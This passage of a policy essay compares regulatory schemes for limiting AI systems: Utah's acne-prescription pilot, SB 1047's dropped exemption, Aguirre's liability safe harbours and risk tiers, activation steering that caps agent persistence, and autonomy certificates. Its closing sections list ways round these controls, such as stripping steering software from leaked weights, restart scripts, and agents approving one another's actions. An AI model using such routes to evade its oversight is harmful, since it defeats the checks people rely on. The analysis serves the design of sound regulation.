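Utah has tried a tighter arrangement that limits what the AI can choose and relaxes human checks as cases accumulate. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot that began on 5 October 2026. Nolla Health's AI can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

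| Patients | What a physician checks |
| --- | --- |
| 1 to 100 | Every prescription, before it is issued |
| 101 to 500 | Decisions, after the fact |
| After 500 | A weekly sample |

A small trial is informative enough because the short list of drugs keeps the worst mistake mild. If physicians find no mistakes in the first 100 patients, the true rate of mistakes is very probably below 3 per cent, and 500 patients without a mistake would lower that limit to 0.6 per cent. A rate of 0.6 per cent would still mean 120 wrong prescriptions among 20,000 patients. That may be tolerable for a cream that irritates the skin, but not for isotretinoin, an acne drug taken by mouth that can cause severe birth defects. A trial of 500 patients is also far too small to reveal rare disasters.

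The list is also easy to check, since a pharmacist can see whether a prescription is on it. But if the AI's maker replaced the model after the 500th patient, the record of past cases would be weak evidence about the new model, so the count should start again.

### The exemption that California dropped

Early drafts of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have let developers skip most duties for a large model if they could reasonably rule out that it had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. They would have had to leave a margin for safety and for changes that others might make after release, and to certify their conclusion under penalty of perjury.

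Critics objected that no developer could honestly certify what a model would be unable to do, especially before training it. Lawmakers also narrowed the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so an exemption would have helped few small developers. They removed the exemption before the bill passed, probably for both reasons. Claude Opus 5 has since become better at hacking without being trained to, which supports the critics' objection.

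### Aguirre's safe harbours

The physicist Anthony Aguirre has made the most detailed proposal for giving developers lighter duties in return for limits on their systems. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the gravest dangers come from systems that combine autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing the tasks well). He reasons that a system lacking one of these should be easier to control, so he wants the law to reward developers for leaving one out.

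His quickest tool is liability, since courts can apply it before a regulator exists. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would face strict liability, meaning that they pay for harm even if they were not at fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any company responsible. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could return to ordinary liability, which in the United States requires fault, through any of five safe harbours:

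| Safe harbour | What the developer must show |
| --- | --- |
| Small | Computing power at least ten times below Aguirre's caps |
| Weak | Performance roughly below human experts at the intended tasks |
| Narrow | A fixed and quite limited set of tasks that the system was built for |
| Passive | Very little ability to act or do complex tasks without a person, "even under modest modification" |
| Guaranteed safe | A proof of safety, or a negligible level of expected harm |

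For the last four, an agency or an approved auditor would have to accept a safety case. For the first, the developer would only supply credible estimates of its computing power, which is by far the cheapest option but also the weakest. Aguirre's cap on training is 10²⁷ operations, so the safe harbour's limit could be set at 10²⁶, and some frontier Claude models in 2026 were below that. The safe harbour might therefore give ordinary liability to systems strong in all three properties, the very systems the scheme is meant to deter. However, Aguirre's wording allows a lower limit, and his way of counting would raise the models' totals.

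### How he would count computing power

Aguirre counts all the computation that could have affected a model's output, including training, fine-tuning, data preparation and the work of any other model that supplied data. For a distilled model, this includes training the larger model that served as its teacher. If a developer trains a teacher with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and then a student with 2 × 10²⁵, the student's total is 5.2 × 10²⁶, which is under the cap but too high for the safe harbour. The EU's count would leave out the teacher's training, so the student's total would be mostly its own 2 × 10²⁵.

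This would close the gap that distillation opens in current laws, but developers could still get around it. The count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input, so a developer could pay people to edit a teacher model's text and argue that the teacher no longer counts. Discarded trial models do not count either, so a developer could run many trials to find the best training recipe and report only the final run.

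Aguirre's other cap limits use to 10²⁰ operations a second, which by his estimates takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. GPT-4 needed about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations for each token, so parallel copies of it could produce about 180,000 tokens a second under the cap, roughly 25,000 times the pace of human thought. Aguirre calculates that in early 2025 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 needed about 10²⁰ operations a second, the entire cap, to keep pace with one person on a set of hard puzzles. The same cap thus allowed either a very large number of copies of a weaker model or one strong model at human speed, and better algorithms have since made it possible to do more with each operation.

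### The five tiers

Aguirre wants regulation to eventually take over from liability, with lighter rules replacing the safe harbours. The tiers in the *Appendixes* to Keep The Future Human depend on how many of the three properties are strong.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
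| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Authority approves a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk, plus features such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above either cap on computing power | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap |

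A system has strong autonomy if it can do multi-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone can easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it can handle tasks it was not specifically trained for and readily learns new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best or, if it is a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

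Aguirre names examples for each property. He does not rate every system on all three, but his definitions settle most of the remaining cells.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Weak | Weak | Strong | RT-1 |
| GPT-4 as a chat model | Weak | Strong | Weak | RT-1 |
| GPT-4 with tools that let it work by itself | Strong | Strong | Weak | RT-2 |
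| o3 as a chat model | Weak | Strong | Strong | RT-2 |
| o3 with tools that let it work by itself | Strong | Strong | Strong | RT-3 |

Adding web access, memory and control of a computer thus moves a chat model up one tier without any change to its weights. The new duties can take effect too late, because the developer of an RT-3 system must get its plan approved before training. o3 would have finished training as an RT-2 system, and a customer could add the tools a year later.

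Whether tools alone make a model autonomous depends on how reliable it is. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes a 20-step task only 12 per cent of the time, while one that is right 97 per cent of the time finishes it more than half the time. GPT-4 with tools was often closer to the 90 per cent model. But the definition also covers systems that somebody can "easily" make autonomous, and Aguirre writes that software wrappers can turn language models into agents. Read literally, his test might put even plain GPT-4 in RT-2, although he lists it as weak in autonomy.

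Counting properties also treats every pair of properties alike. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses Aguirre's three properties and considers a future self-driving car that outperforms any human driver. The car's high autonomy and intelligence would put it in RT-2, yet the Consensus rates its risk of escaping human control as negligible because it can only drive. An expert system for virology that only answers questions would be in RT-1, a lower tier, though it could do far more harm. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that such a system should probably be in a higher tier. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* avoids the problem by rating capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field, and usage and safety separately, and using the highest rating to set the tier.

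### Limits on agency and autonomy

Other researchers would limit how independently a model acts without limiting its intelligence. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose to do this inside the model. They divide agency into preference rigidity (keeping the same preferences from task to task), independent operation (going ahead without asking) and goal persistence (pursuing a goal despite obstacles).

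A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, h. Boddy and Joseph would run a model through many tasks and train a probe, a simple formula that uses h to estimate a trait such as how persistent the model is being. They would use another probe to find a direction, v, in which to push the numbers. The developer sets a target between −1 and 1 on a slider, and software then replaces h with h + αv, adjusting the strength α until the first probe's estimate reaches the target.

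Regulators could test agents at standard settings and set a limit for each industry. For example, an agent running critical infrastructure might have low independence but high persistence. Insurers could charge more for higher settings, and governments could ban the development of agents above some maximum.

The method is attractive because it acts on the model's internal state, so a model that hides its intentions in what it writes would find it harder to evade. But Boddy and Joseph have not tested it on agency and say that it needs validation. They build on work by Chen and colleagues, who adjusted a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and wealth. Persistence may be harder to control, because it shows over hundreds of steps and may not correspond to a single direction in the model's internal state.

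*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy by what is left for the user to do.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked, while the user plans and decides |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; the user can take over at any time |
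| 3 | Consultant | Plans and works for long stretches, and asks the user for advice |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone except when it is stuck or needs consent for an important action |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything; the user can only watch or switch it off |

Under one proposal, a developer would choose an AI agent's level of autonomy separately from its ability, since even a very capable agent can consult its user before each action. An outside body would test the agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate. The certificate would cover only the model, tools and setting tested, and the developer would have to renew it if any of them changed.

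To find an agent's level, testers would let it attempt a set of tasks alone, then add human help step by step until it reached a pass mark. This procedure mixes up autonomy and capability, which the essay wants to separate. Suppose two agents both work without ever consulting anyone. The better one passes alone and gets level 5, while the worse one passes only after a person helps with the planning and gets level 2. The worse agent would be certified as a close collaborator, even though it will still act without asking when a customer runs it, and will make more mistakes. Testers could avoid this by recording when the agent stops to ask, whether or not it succeeds.

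### Getting round the limits

All four schemes are open to most of the five forms of arbitrage, in different ways.

| | EU narrow-task exemption | Aguirre's tiers and safe harbours | Agency limits | Autonomy certificates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bunching | Tools that stop just short of recommending a decision | Models kept just below expert level | Agents set just under the limit | Agents that ask for approval once per task |
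| Substitution | A very strong model doing an exempt task | Great skill in one dangerous subject | More skill and better tools at the same setting | More skill at the same level |
| Unlocking | A customer uses the tool for something else | Somebody adds tools to a passive model | Somebody with the weights turns the control off | A script approves every request |
| Pooling | Several exempt tools together shape a decision | Narrow systems combined into a general one | A program restarts an agent that gives up | Certified agents that approve each other's work |
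| Relabelling | Declaring a narrow purpose | Declaring a short list of intended tasks | Difficult, because the limit rests on a measurement | Counting another AI as the user |

The EU's scheme is the most exposed to relabelling, though the Act partly addresses this. It defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's sales materials and statements as well as its instructions and technical documents. If a company told regulators one thing and customers another, as Tesla did with its driving software, its advertising would count as evidence of the system's purpose. A customer who changes an exempt system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk also takes on the provider's duties. But the Act asks each provider to assess its own system, so it deals less well with several exempt tools that together steer a decision. Under MAIAM's stricter rules on purpose, a system declared for education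 still goes into a higher tier if its capability or autonomy calls for one.

Aguirre welcomes bunching, and hopes that heavy liability will keep companies from combining all three properties until they can show that the result is safe. This makes sense if the missing property is hard to add back, but he admits that it may not be, because pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others. He suggests training models with weak planning ability, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do.

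He would give open-weight models no exemption on unlocking, and would have regulators assume that people will remove any removable safeguard from a widely available model. Few general open models could then count as passive, because adding tools to one is a modest modification. AlphaFold could still count as narrow, because turning it into a general assistant would mean training a new model.

Aguirre favours building general and highly capable systems from limited parts, provided that people can monitor and understand how the parts work together. His caps count the computing power of all the networks that contribute to an output, so splitting a system into pieces would not lower its total. But the caps are high, and below them a pool of narrow or passive systems could be general, autonomous and highly capable while the developer of each part claimed a safe harbour. The Singapore Consensus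 also notes that some combinations of safe queries can be unsafe. A regulator would have to assess the assembled system, which may belong to a customer unknown to the developers.

Boddy and Joseph would test agents under adversarial conditions to see whether they stay within their limits, which would reveal controls that clever prompts can defeat. These tests would not help once somebody has the weights, because they can run the model without the software that adjusts h. Even if the model stays on the developer's servers, a customer could replace the missing persistence with a few lines of code that tell the agent to try again whenever it stops. Limits on agency therefore have to cover the software around a model too.

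Certificate renewal deals well with new tools, which would otherwise be the easiest way to make an agent more powerful at the same level. But Feng and colleagues define a user as a person or another AI, so a level 4 agent could get all its approvals from a second agent and keep its certificate with no person involved. A regulator could fix this by requiring a human approver for important actions.

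That person would still have to pay attention. Feng and colleagues ask how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" and leave the question open. They also point out that a level 4 agent that needs only a single click to do something is about as risky as a level 5 agent that does the same thing without asking. Drivers of partly automated cars grew less attentive within a month, and somebody approving an agent's hundredth routine request has even less to keep them alert.
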